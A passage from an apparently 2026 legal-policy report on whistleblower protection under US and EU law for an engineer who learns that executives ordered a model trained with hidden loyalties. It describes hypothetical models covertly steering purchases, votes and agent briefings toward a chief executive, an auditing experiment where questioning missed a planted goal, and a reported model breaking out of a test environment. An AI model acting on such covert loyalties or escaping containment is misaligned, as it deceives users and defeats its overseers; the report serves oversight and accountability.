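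Wynn-Williams sued in federal court that June to have the arbitration order set aside. In *Complaint*, Wynn-Williams (2026) argues that Meta is punishing her for what she told regulators and Congress as well as for the memoir. Meta answered at an August hearing that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. She was still under the order in early December, when Wilkins (2026) quoted her in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* as saying that she had begun to censor herself without meaning to.

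Whistleblower statutes protect Wynn-Williams's reports to the SEC and Congress much better than they protect her book. But someone who might owe $50,000 for a badly chosen sentence may become cautious about everything she says, including those reports. Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on forced arbitration may not help. It covers disputes about retaliation under the act, and Meta can argue that it is only enforcing a contract. Wynn-Williams would have to persuade a court that enforcing the contract is itself retaliation.

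Attaullah Baig's case is a more direct test of the law an AI engineer would use. Baig was head of security at WhatsApp, which Meta owns. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, he said that 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and that Meta was breaking the FTC order under which it had paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019. He wrote to Zuckerberg in January 2024 and later told him he had also reported to the SEC. Meta dismissed him soon afterwards, and he sued under Sarbanes-Oxley in September 2025.

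Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's suit in March 2026 but left him free to try again. She found that he hadn't sufficiently alleged that he reported breaches of the SEC's rules on cybersecurity disclosures, and hadn't set out the elements of securities or wire fraud (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit*, 2026). She also found that his reports didn't concern internal accounting controls (Kim, *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*, 2026).

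Baig's first attempt failed even though he had a senior post, specific facts, an existing FTC order and a report to the SEC. An engineer who only told a manager that a secret order "deceives our users" could also lose. California's section 1102.5 seems to fit a report like Baig's better because it isn't limited to fraud.

### Evidence of a hidden loyalty

Haugen and Zatko each compared a company's public claims with what it did in private, and in that respect both are good models for the engineer. An engineer who has received one of the three orders could compare it with a published promise of neutrality. Haugen also told senators that regulating Facebook was like regulating cars by watching them drive down the highway. An evaluator who can only question a model is in much the same position as those outside regulators.

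The cases are less helpful on evidence. Facebook's researchers wrote down what they found because the company paid them to study its products, and they had no reason to hide the results from colleagues. A chief executive who orders a political slant has good reason to do it aloud and tell only a few people. The engineer may have only a training run, some examples that each look harmless, and a memory of the conversation. Even copies of the examples would show the slant but not who asked for it.

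A witness's testimony about a spoken order is evidence, but it has to be detailed. The Next Web's *Meta wins dismissal of WhatsApp privacy suit as judge questions whistleblower detail* describes a suit alleging that Meta can read encrypted WhatsApp messages. A judge dismissed it because the complaint didn't adequately explain how the whistleblowers knew, although the claims might still be true and the plaintiffs could refile. Unlike the evaluator, the engineer could say who gave the order, when, in what words and who else was in the room.

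An engineer who reports a hidden loyalty in a model has one advantage over Haugen, because the loyalty remains in the model's weights until someone retrains it, whereas Haugen's documents recorded what Facebook knew at one time. If the engineer's account is detailed enough for a regulator to demand the weights and training data, the regulator could test the claim directly. But the regulator would have to act before the company replaced the model, and neither the SEC nor the FTC moved quickly on Haugen's or Zatko's complaints.

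The engineer is also unlikely to be able to rely on an order like Twitter's. Google, Meta and X (formerly Twitter) are all under FTC orders, but those concern users' personal information. They might apply if a model under the control order passed private conversations to the chief executive, but not if it only recommended the partner's hotel or praised a candidate. Without an order that covers the conduct, the FTC would have to prove the deception from the beginning and usually couldn't fine the company for a first offence. State attorneys general can seek penalties for a first offence. California's can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, so the total could be large for a chatbot with millions of users.

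An engineer who still works at the company can learn little from either case about the risk of being fired. Haugen had left before anyone knew what she had done, and Zatko had already lost his job and settled. The engineer might also find Congress less welcoming. Senators from both parties praised Haugen because they were all worried about harm to children. If the engineer reported that a model was secretly helping one party's candidate, that party's senators would have a reason to doubt the story.

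## The EU AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the whistleblower directive

In the European Union, someone like Attaullah Baig wouldn't have to present a complaint about harm to users as one about harm to investors. The whistleblower directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), requires every member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, consumer protection and personal data. Since August 2, 2026, those breaches have included violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

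As with California's section 1102.5, the report has to concern a breach of the law, and a danger alone isn't enough. The directive does cover breaches that are very likely to occur, so an engineer could report one of the three orders before the company releases the model. It also covers attempts to conceal breaches and, according to Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the directive for people working in AI, conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose.

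The AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended act. A Californian developer that does this is therefore covered even if it trains its models at home. Whether the whistleblower directive protects a Californian employee is a separate question, and it matters only if the order to manipulate the model breaches a law that the directive covers.

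### The ban on manipulation

The AI Act bans a short list of practices, and Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, sets out the conditions, and a case must meet all of them. Someone must put on the market, put into service or use an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The aim or effect must be to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they choose something they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. This must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or somebody else.

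All three orders meet the opening condition once the company releases a chatbot or agent built on the model. The condition on techniques also looks promising for the engineer, because the act's preamble describes techniques that people aren't consciously aware of, and people using a model with a hidden loyalty don't know about the loyalty. The company would answer that a warm description of the partner hotel's breakfast contains nothing false. But the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which courts don't have to follow, treat both false and misleading information as deceptive. A recommendation that looks impartial but isn't could count as misleading.

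According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the act's ban on manipulation applies even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. The evaluator, who never heard the order, would then not have to prove that a skewed result was deliberate. The act covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those meant to distort it, though the company would point to the word "purposefully" in the text.

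Distortion is a question of degree, so an order to manipulate a model has to work reasonably well before it becomes illegal under this article. In the experiment with undisclosed sponsored products, the chatbot changed what people bought, which is the kind of evidence a regulator would want. The favouritism that Finke and Casper measured in existing models was much weaker and would probably not impair anyone's judgement appreciably.

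The last condition, significant harm, is the hardest to meet. The preamble mentions harm to physical or psychological health and to financial interests, including harm that accumulates over time. This covers more than SB 53's single-incident rule, which excludes the $1.5 billion in small overcharges under the commercial order. Article 5 has no such rule and refers to harm to a "group of persons" as well as to individuals. But $15 isn't a significant loss to any one shopper, and no court has decided whether to add together the losses of different shoppers. The engineer would have a much better case if the partner were a lender and the model steered people into loans that cost them thousands more than the alternative.

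The ban also leaves some room for advertising. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that, under the guidelines, personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative. The company would describe the commercial order as advertising in the form of advice, but advertising that nobody can recognise is a poor example of lawful advertising.

The political order probably wouldn't meet the ban's harm requirement. A voter who chooses another candidate after reading slanted answers has suffered no injury to health or finances. The preamble's list of harms isn't exhaustive, so a regulator could argue that depriving a group of a fair election harms it significantly, but it would be hard to show how many votes the model changed. Elsewhere, the act treats election influence as a high-risk use that companies may pursue under safeguards, which suggests that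 legislators didn't mean to ban it here.

Whether the control order qualifies depends on what the agent does. If it hides a safety warning about the chief executive's chemical plant, one badly injured worker could be enough. If it only leaves an awkward complaint out of a briefing, someone would have to show who was hurt. The engineer would still find it difficult to predict a particular harm from a general tendency, but that harm can be far smaller than under SB 53.

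### What the maker of a model must write down

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act place duties on the makers of general-purpose models, the versatile kind behind most chatbots, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Under Article 53, the maker must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, on request. An annex requires this documentation to cover, among other things, the main design choices and the reasons for them, how the maker obtained and selected the training data, and "what the model is designed to optimise for".

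If a company that had given any of the three orders wrote that its model optimises for helpful and accurate answers, and did not mention the slanted examples, its documentation would be incomplete or false. SB 53 also lets an engineer report a broken written promise, but the company chooses what to promise, whereas the AI Act specifies in advance what the documentation must cover.

The company's best answer is that a model in training optimises a mathematical measure of how well its output matches the preferred examples, and that an honest description of that measure wouldn't mention the chief executive. The engineer can reply that the documentation must also explain how staff selected the data, and that whoever selected the slanted examples had a reason. The engineer has the stronger argument, and it applies equally to all three orders because it doesn't require any of them to cause a particular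 harm.

Businesses that build products on the model are also entitled to information about what it can and can't do. Under the control order, these businesses are among those deceived, because they install an agent that will put another company's chief executive first. The published summary of training content, also required by Article 53, would help less because it describes sources in broad terms and could easily fail to reveal a few thousand slanted examples written in-house.

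Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this group, and the hypothetical developer's model used ten times that many. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against tampering. Systemic risks include harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely. The act sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to count as systemic.

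The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. It lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, especially when the model targets large populations or powerful decision-makers who can't detect the influence. The political order fits this description closely, and so does the control order if the agent works for senior officials. The commercial order fits less well, since steering hotel bookings is hard to present as a threat to society, though steering investments or medicines the same way might qualify.

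The Code's definition isn't limited to outsiders who misuse a model, such as a foreign government running a propaganda campaign, although a company could argue that the Code is about them. A developer that trained a model to behave in a way the developer was supposed to assess, and left this out of its safety report to the AI Office, could hardly claim to have assessed the risk. A more serious objection is that the act ties systemic risk to a model's most advanced capabilities. Slanting an answer about a candidate takes no advanced capability, but doing it persuasively and unnoticed in millions of separate conversations arguably does.

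OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Article 55 binds all of them regardless. A breach of the Code isn't automatically a breach of the law, so an engineer should report a breach of Article 55 and use the Code as evidence of what the article requires. Signing the Code also doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only formal technical standards can do that. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't yet asked for any on general-purpose models.

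### Systems meant to influence elections

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence the result of an election or how people vote. It leaves out tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans a campaign's travel. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. In principle a company could sell an openly partisan chatbot if it met those requirements.

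The political order seems to match this entry exactly, but the act defines an intended purpose by what the company puts in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation, and a secret purpose appears in none of them. Read literally, the definition would let a company avoid the rules by hiding the purpose that triggers them. A regulator would surely resist that reading, and an engineer who could testify to the order would be best placed to help.

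These high-risk rules do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that legislators signed in July, moved their start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. They will not be in force for France's presidential election in April 2027, about eight months before the new date. Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, but developers replace their models so often that few chatbots would stay exempt for long. Until the rules start, an engineer who reported only that the company had skipped the high-risk checks would be reporting lawful conduct.

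Once the rules start, only the AI Office will enforce them against assistants that a developer builds on its own model. The amended act lists courts and elections under the same heading, but it reserves the use of AI in courts for national authorities and leaves elections with the AI Office. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission's page on its complaints tool excludes the whole heading, so someone reporting manipulation should go by the regulation.

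An order to slant a model politically is much easier to challenge under EU law if the favoured party is standing in an EU country. A chief executive in California may well care most about an American candidate. The AI Act still applies if the company offers the same model in Europe, but a slant about an election in Ohio has little effect on European voters.

### ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act

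The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services that carry or find other people's content. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had declared far more users than the threshold, according to the title of PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

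From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service and algorithms pose, including risks to elections and fundamental rights. An independent auditor must check its work every year. If OpenAI's leaders had issued the political order and left it out of the risk assessment, they would have broken a duty that expressly covers elections, and the Commission wouldn't have to show that the order changed any votes.

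The designation may not cover every conversation because it rests on ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people use the chatbot without necessarily searching the web, but they think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Even if a court disagreed, a hidden loyalty would be hard to confine to chat, because it sits in the weights of the same model that reads and summarises search results. Vermeulen and Lemoine also note that outside researchers will be able to request data for work on systemic risks, which could give an evaluator evidence that isn't available from chatting with the model.

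The Commission has already investigated a platform over something like the political order. In January 2025, amid complaints that X was promoting political content its owner Elon Musk favoured, the Commission told the company to hand over internal documents about its recommendation algorithm and preserve records of later changes. A year later it extended the investigation to X's move to a recommendation system based on Grok. Its €120 million fine against X in December 2025 was for other matters, including misleading verification badges. An investigator needs to know about a change before asking for records of it, and someone inside the company could report it.

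It is doubtful whether the directive protects that person. Its annex lists the laws it covers, including the Digital Markets Act, a companion law about the largest technology companies' market power, but not the DSA. The engineer would have to argue that the breach also concerned a listed law or the EU's internal market more generally. Member states can protect more than the directive requires, so the answer may differ by country. An engineer reporting the political order would therefore do better to cite the AI Act's documentation duty first and the DSA second.

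### Hidden payment in consumer law

The whistleblower directive's list of covered laws includes the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which forbids businesses to mislead consumers and blacklists some practices as unfair in every case. The blacklist includes showing search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking, and disguising paid promotion as editorial content.

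If a shopper asks the model for a hotel and the partner chain has paid to be recommended first, the commercial order comes very close to the first of these. The engineer wouldn't have to prove what users expect of a chatbot or that the payment changed anyone's mind, the main difficulties with the American deception theory. A company might object that a paragraph of advice isn't a list of search results. That objection is weak if the assistant searches the web for hotels, but stronger if it answers from memory.

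The blacklist is less useful when nobody has paid for the promotion. An assistant that quietly promotes its maker's products would come under the general rules on misleading omissions, which require a regulator to show that the average consumer might have decided differently had they known. American law on deception has the same weakness.

The directive on unfair practices protects consumers' decisions about buying and using products. These include choosing or paying for an assistant but not voting, so a company that advertised neutrality while following the political order could still be in breach. The control order usually affects companies and public bodies, which this law doesn't protect. If the agent copied personal information to the chief executive, the copying would probably breach the EU's data protection law, which is also on the whistleblower directive's list.

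The laws differ a good deal in how soon they apply and how much they can cost.

| | In force for these orders | Maximum fine | Covered by the whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Since February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Yes |
| AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Yes |
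| AI Act, election-influencing systems | From December 2, 2027 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Yes, once the rules apply |
| Digital Services Act, systemic risks | From January 2027 for ChatGPT | 6% of worldwide turnover | Not listed |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Set nationally; at least 4% of turnover in the countries affected, in coordinated cases | Yes |

Where the table gives two figures for the AI Act, the higher one is the limit for a large company. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, companies generally have until August 2027 to meet the duties on general-purpose models for any model they put on the market before August 2, 2025, so an engineer should check the model's release date.

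### Who the directive protects

Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the whistleblower directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). Unlike SB 53, Article 87 does not require the reporter's job to involve safety.

The directive protects people who learned of the breach through their work, broadly defined. Koivula and Koch list employees, self-employed people, shareholders, members of management bodies, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, subcontractors, suppliers and people who have since left. The directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report, and individuals who help someone make it. Support organisations don't qualify as helpers, because the term covers only individuals.

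The evaluator is much better protected under these rules than under American law. The directive explicitly covers contractors' staff and the organisations that whistleblowers work for. It lists ending a contract for services early and blacklisting someone across an industry as examples of retaliation. If a developer stopped hiring a testing firm because one of the firm's evaluators had gone to a regulator, both the evaluator and the firm could complain. Neither California's nor New York's statute clearly gives them that right. The directive also covers volunteers, so an evaluator who tests models under an unpaid partnership needn't prove that the partnership was a contract.

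To be protected, a whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and within the directive's scope. They may report to their employer or directly to an authority, but may go to the press only in limited circumstances. The directive also limits their liability for disclosing trade secrets. These rules are particularly important when the chief executive ordered the manipulation and the evidence is confidential.

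### Proof, compensation and national gaps

A whistleblower who goes to court must show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The law then presumes that the employer was retaliating. JD Supra's *EU Whistleblower Directive* explains that the employer must prove it acted on "duly justified grounds". The Californian engineer normally has to show first that the report contributed to the dismissal, although the state's presumption for dismissals within 90 days comes close to the European rule. The European presumption has no time limit, so it still helps when an employer waits before retaliating.

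The directive's *Chapter VI Protection Measures* (2020) requires countries to provide "remedies and full compensation" for damage that whistleblowers suffer. Whistleblowers can ask for temporary relief while a case continues, and they can cite their report in their defence if the company sues them for defamation or breach of confidence. No contract can take these rights away, including an agreement to settle disputes in private arbitration. An employer would therefore find it much harder to use an arbitration clause as Meta did against Sarah Wynn-Williams, at least over a report that the directive protects. The directive does not offer whistleblowers a reward.

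All of this depends on national law, because a directive binds governments, and an employee generally can't enforce one against a private company. Member states were supposed to pass their own laws by December 2021, and many were late. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay. Koivula and Koch report that every member state had adopted a law by July 2025, but in 2024 the Commission had found faults in several of them, including in which breaches they covered and how they protected against retaliation. Compensation also varies, and some countries offer damages beyond lost pay.

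The AI Act may have opened a new gap in protection. A national law that copied the directive's list of covered subjects in 2022 doesn't include the AI Act, and countries had not yet added it when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide. If an engineer in such a country were dismissed after reporting false model documentation, the company could argue that national law doesn't cover the report. The engineer could answer that the AI Act is a regulation, which binds companies directly, and that Article 87 therefore applies whatever the national list contains. The engineer's argument seems stronger, but a dismissed employee might have to test it in court.

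A reporter could reduce the risk by also describing a breach of an older law. The commercial order, for example, may break consumer law, which has been on the list from the beginning. The same approach helps anyone who reported before August 2, 2026, since the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a support group Koch founded, argues that the AI Act was already covered as a product safety law.

### What an engineer in California gains

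The engineer in the example works in California under a Californian contract and gains little protection from the directive. AIWI says in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that a California-based employee can report to the AI Office but won't receive EU protection from retaliation. According to Koivula and Koch, the directive protects people who work in the EU, even under a foreign contract, and people outside the EU if an EU employment contract governs the job, regardless of citizenship.

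Two members of the same post-training team could receive the same order and have different rights. An employee in Paris could report it to the AI Office under the directive's protection, while one in San Francisco would depend on American law, which wasn't written for reports to EU authorities. A colleague in London or Zurich, where several AI companies have research teams, is also outside the EU and would have to rely on British or Swiss law.

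California's section 1102.5 protects reports about violations of state or federal law, which doesn't include the AI Act. If the engineer told the AI Office only that the company's documentation was false under Article 53, section 1102.5 probably wouldn't apply. If the report also explained how the order deceived Californian consumers, the section would cover its subject, but a court might still doubt that a foreign regulator is a "government agency" under the section. None of the authorities listed in SB 53 is European. The engineer could remove most of the doubt with little extra effort by sending the same facts to California's attorney general at the same time.

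AIWI suggests that the SEC may also offer protection if the information shows that the company misled its shareholders. That requires a separate report to the SEC, so the report to the AI Office adds no American protection by itself, though it doesn't necessarily remove any.

The Code of Practice offers more limited help to people outside Europe. It lists, as signs of a healthy attitude to risk, telling staff each year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against anyone who gives authorities information about systemic risks. Signatories' commitments cover their models, most of which they train in the United States. An engineer who sued over the Code in an American court would be unlikely to win, but the AI Office could ask a signatory why it had dismissed someone who reported a concern.

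Europe mainly offers this engineer a regulator with the power to find out whether the report is true. The FTC and the SEC can also investigate, but neither has a department whose job is to examine AI models.

### Reporting to the AI Office

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool on November 24, 2025. AIWI calls it the world's first channel dedicated to AI. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider can submit a report and documents anonymously in any official EU language. They can then answer questions through a secure inbox and remain anonymous. According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, the tool takes reports about makers of general-purpose models and about the systems that the AI Office supervises directly. People could therefore use it to report any of the three orders.

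According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office acknowledges a report within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it is the right authority. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it reports back on what it has done. That is quick compared with the experience of Haugen and Zatko, though the feedback may only be that the report is still under review.

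Two other routes to the AI Office do not suit an insider who wants to stay anonymous. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, a form open to the public, requires a name and excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which give the engineer the strongest grounds for complaint. Businesses that build on someone else's model can use a separate route to complain about those articles, but they must also identify themselves. Such a business might complain if it noticed that its agents kept favouring the developer's chief executive.

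Confidentiality matters more for the Californian engineer than for anyone the directive protects. AIWI reports that three staff members receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent before passing on anything that identifies them. AIWI advised the Commission on the tool, but says it can't verify how these safeguards work in practice. A company under investigation is entitled to see much of the evidence against it. The amended AI Act lets the AI Office negotiate what it hands over and keeps internal documents out of the file, but a detailed account of the order could still identify the person who reported it, as it could at the FTC.

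The AI Office has had enforcement powers over the makers of general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini, it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, require changes, impose fines and, in serious cases, ask a company to withdraw the model. Access to the model is the most useful of these powers for finding a hidden loyalty, because questioning alone did not uncover the planted goal in the auditing experiment.

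The Digital Omnibus adds inspection powers for chatbots and agents that a developer builds on its own model. Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can't enter offices outside the EU, but they can order the company to explain its system and keep all the data they consider necessary. The company faces penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day it refuses. An order to keep data would preserve the evidence even if the company retrained the model.

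The Commission may be slow to use any of this. It has described informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its preferred first step. These work well when a company has misunderstood a rule. If the company's leaders have ordered a deception, though, a dialogue warns them that someone is suspicious, so the engineer would be wise to ask in the report that a preservation order be issued before any dialogue starts.

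The system has no track record yet. In an article published before August 2026, the training company AI CERTs found no public figures on how many reports the tool had received. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced any case that began with such a report, or any decision under the ban on manipulation, and no court appears to have ruled on a retaliation claim under Article 87.

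## Proposed US federal whistleblower laws

Congress has passed nothing like Article 87. Since 2025, its members have proposed several laws to protect people who report wrongdoing or danger involving AI, but none appears to have been enacted by early December 2026. A federal law would matter most to engineers in states that give private employees little protection. Legislators often reuse old text, so the wording of a failed bill can reappear in a later one.

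The most complete proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House). Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the Senate bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. He had written to Sam Altman the year before about OpenAI's allegedly illegal non-disclosure agreements, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

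The bill protects reports of what the reporter reasonably believes is an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a danger.

### Breaches of federal law

The lawbreaking provision covers any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI, which is far broader than Sarbanes-Oxley. An engineer could report the commercial order as a deceptive practice under section 5 of the FTC Act without mentioning investors. The bill also protects reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", so it would close the gap that GAO found for people who report to the FTC, at least where AI is involved.

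The bill would also protect some people outside the developer, because it defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work, not just AI companies. If a hotel chain pays for hidden recommendations, someone in its marketing department has probably seen the contract and could report the arrangement with the same protection as the engineer. The political and control orders need no paying partner, so they are less likely to have such a witness.

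The political order is harder to connect to a federal law. The engineer could rely on the FTC's theory that secretly slanted answers deceive users, and the slant might also break campaign finance law. A developer that promised neutrality in a federal contract and delivered a slanted model may have violated the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for federal money. That act already forbids retaliation and gives successful whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, so the engineer may not need a new law in that case.

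The control order could break several federal laws, depending on what the agent does. Selling a disloyal agent as an obedient one may be wire fraud. If the agent hides a safety complaint from an official who regulates the company, the engineer could cite the federal crime of concealing a material fact from the government by a trick or scheme. Prosecutors usually have to show that the company had a duty to disclose the fact.

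The company might invoke an exception for common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor or a map application, but the argument is weak. If the model recommended the partner's hotels inside a map, the company could say that the report concerned an ordinary map. However, the engineer is reporting how staff trained the model, and the bill's definition of AI separately includes machine learning techniques.

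### Dangers and the company's response

The other kind of AI violation is a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues regard protecting people who warn of danger as the bill's defining feature. They give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who warned the government of that risk beforehand.

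The addition of national security matters for the control order, since neither SB 53 nor New York's law mentions it. Suppose the developer sells agents to the Defense Department, and the loyalty leads them to play down faults in the developer's own products when officials compare suppliers. Nobody has died, and the loss may be far below $1 billion, but the department can no longer trust advice it uses to buy military equipment. The engineer could name the customer, the kind of task and what the agent would leave out, which makes the danger fairly specific. A general warning that the model "favours the boss" would be much weaker.

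The commercial and political orders would rarely qualify as dangers. Overpriced hotel rooms do not threaten safety or security. Covert influence over an election arguably threatens national security, and American officials describe foreign interference that way, but the argument is harder to make when a domestic chief executive favors one candidate.

The words "failure to appropriately respond" are also a problem because they suit a company that learns of a danger it didn't intend and then ignores it. When the leaders created the danger, the engineer can argue that the only appropriate response was to withdraw the order, and that the company fails to respond appropriately every day the order stands. The company could answer that it had no chance to respond because the engineer went straight to the attorney general. If the engineer complains internally first, the company can commission a neutrality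 review and call that its response, even if the people running it report to the chief executive.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete these words. They argue that no federal whistleblower law contains such a condition, that the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and that even a cosmetic response would give the employer a defence. They also say that whistleblowers would have to show both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. That somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the bill protects reports of conduct that the person "reasonably believes" to be a violation. An engineer who heard the chief executive give the order has good reason to believe that a review under the same chief executive won't fix the problem.

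The evaluator would have more trouble with the clause, because someone who sees only skewed results doesn't know whether the company has noticed, investigated or caused them, and so has little basis for a belief about its response. Deleting the clause would help the evaluator more than the engineer, and would add little burden on companies, since the danger would still have to be substantial and specific.

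### Why a hidden loyalty is not a security vulnerability

The bill defines an "AI security vulnerability" as a lapse in security that could allow a person, including a foreign entity, to acquire advanced AI technology "by theft or other means". The definition does not appear to cover secret alterations made under any of the three orders, because the technology stays where it was and the people altering the model have permission to do so.

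The bill requires a lapse in security, and an order from the chief executive isn't one. A lawyer might argue that the chief executive has "acquired" the model by other means, since it now serves one person instead of the company, but the chief executive has gained influence over the model's behaviour, not possession of the technology. The provision could apply if an outsider had planted the loyalty. Security weak enough to let an intruder alter the weights would probably also let the intruder copy them, and an employee could report that weakness without mentioning the loyalty.

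### Who could sue and what they could win

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. A freelance evaluator would qualify, but one employed by a testing firm would have a claim only against the firm, because the developer doesn't pay the evaluator. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any organisation that can influence that person's work under a contract, paid or not. With both changes, a developer that got an evaluator taken off its project for going to the FTC would break the law.

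Unlike many statutes, the bill forbids retaliation that affects the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment. That could help someone like Sarah Wynn-Williams, whose former employer is pursuing her under a severance agreement, to the extent that the company was punishing her for reporting to regulators or Congress. The bill wouldn't protect her book. No contract could waive a worker's rights under the bill or require arbitration before the worker seeks relief.

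Under the bill, as under Sarbanes-Oxley, a worker who suffers retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department and could go to federal court after 180 days without a decision. The bill sets no deadline for filing the complaint, but it borrows the procedures of a federal aviation-safety law, which allows only 90 days. A worker who waited longer could lose the claim, even though the bill allows up to six years to go to court, or three from learning the key facts.

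A worker who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The doubling may be worth little in this industry, where much of the pay is equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court doubled only the salary, the award would equal about one year's total pay for each year lost. They want the bill to count equity explicitly, because courts disagree about whether unvested shares are recoverable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the 2024 open letter, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company backed down after press coverage.

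Gitau and colleagues propose several other amendments that bear on the three orders:

- The bill should protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal. At present an engineer who declines to write slanted examples would have to object aloud to a supervisor to be sure of protection.
- It should cover breaches of state AI laws. An employee who reported a broken SB 53 framework promise would otherwise need some other law's protection, and not every state has one.
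- It should treat the withdrawal of a work visa as retaliation and let the worker stay in the country while the case continues. Many AI researchers depend on their employers for their visas.
- It should prohibit agreements that discourage reports, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does, instead of only making them unenforceable afterwards.
- It should presume retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of a report, as California does.

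They also want penalties beyond what the worker receives. A company could owe up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation. For a developer at SB 53's $500 million threshold, that would be up to $5 million, compared with $10,000 under California's labour law. Individuals who knowingly retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the report concerned a danger to the public. For a chief executive who had given one of the orders, prison would be a more direct penalty than a fine that shareholders pay. The current bill probably wouldn't let the engineer sue that executive personally, because an "employer" has to be somebody who pays the worker.

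Another proposal would let courts put a worker back in the job while the case continues. The aviation law's procedures already allow the Labor Department to order reinstatement after a preliminary finding, but courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce those orders, so a clear rule would still help.

### The defence-bill amendment

Grassley's bill went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee on the day he introduced it. The wtfvote.us tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, tried a faster route by submitting an amendment to S. 4784, the annual bill that authorises military spending, which Congress nearly always passes.

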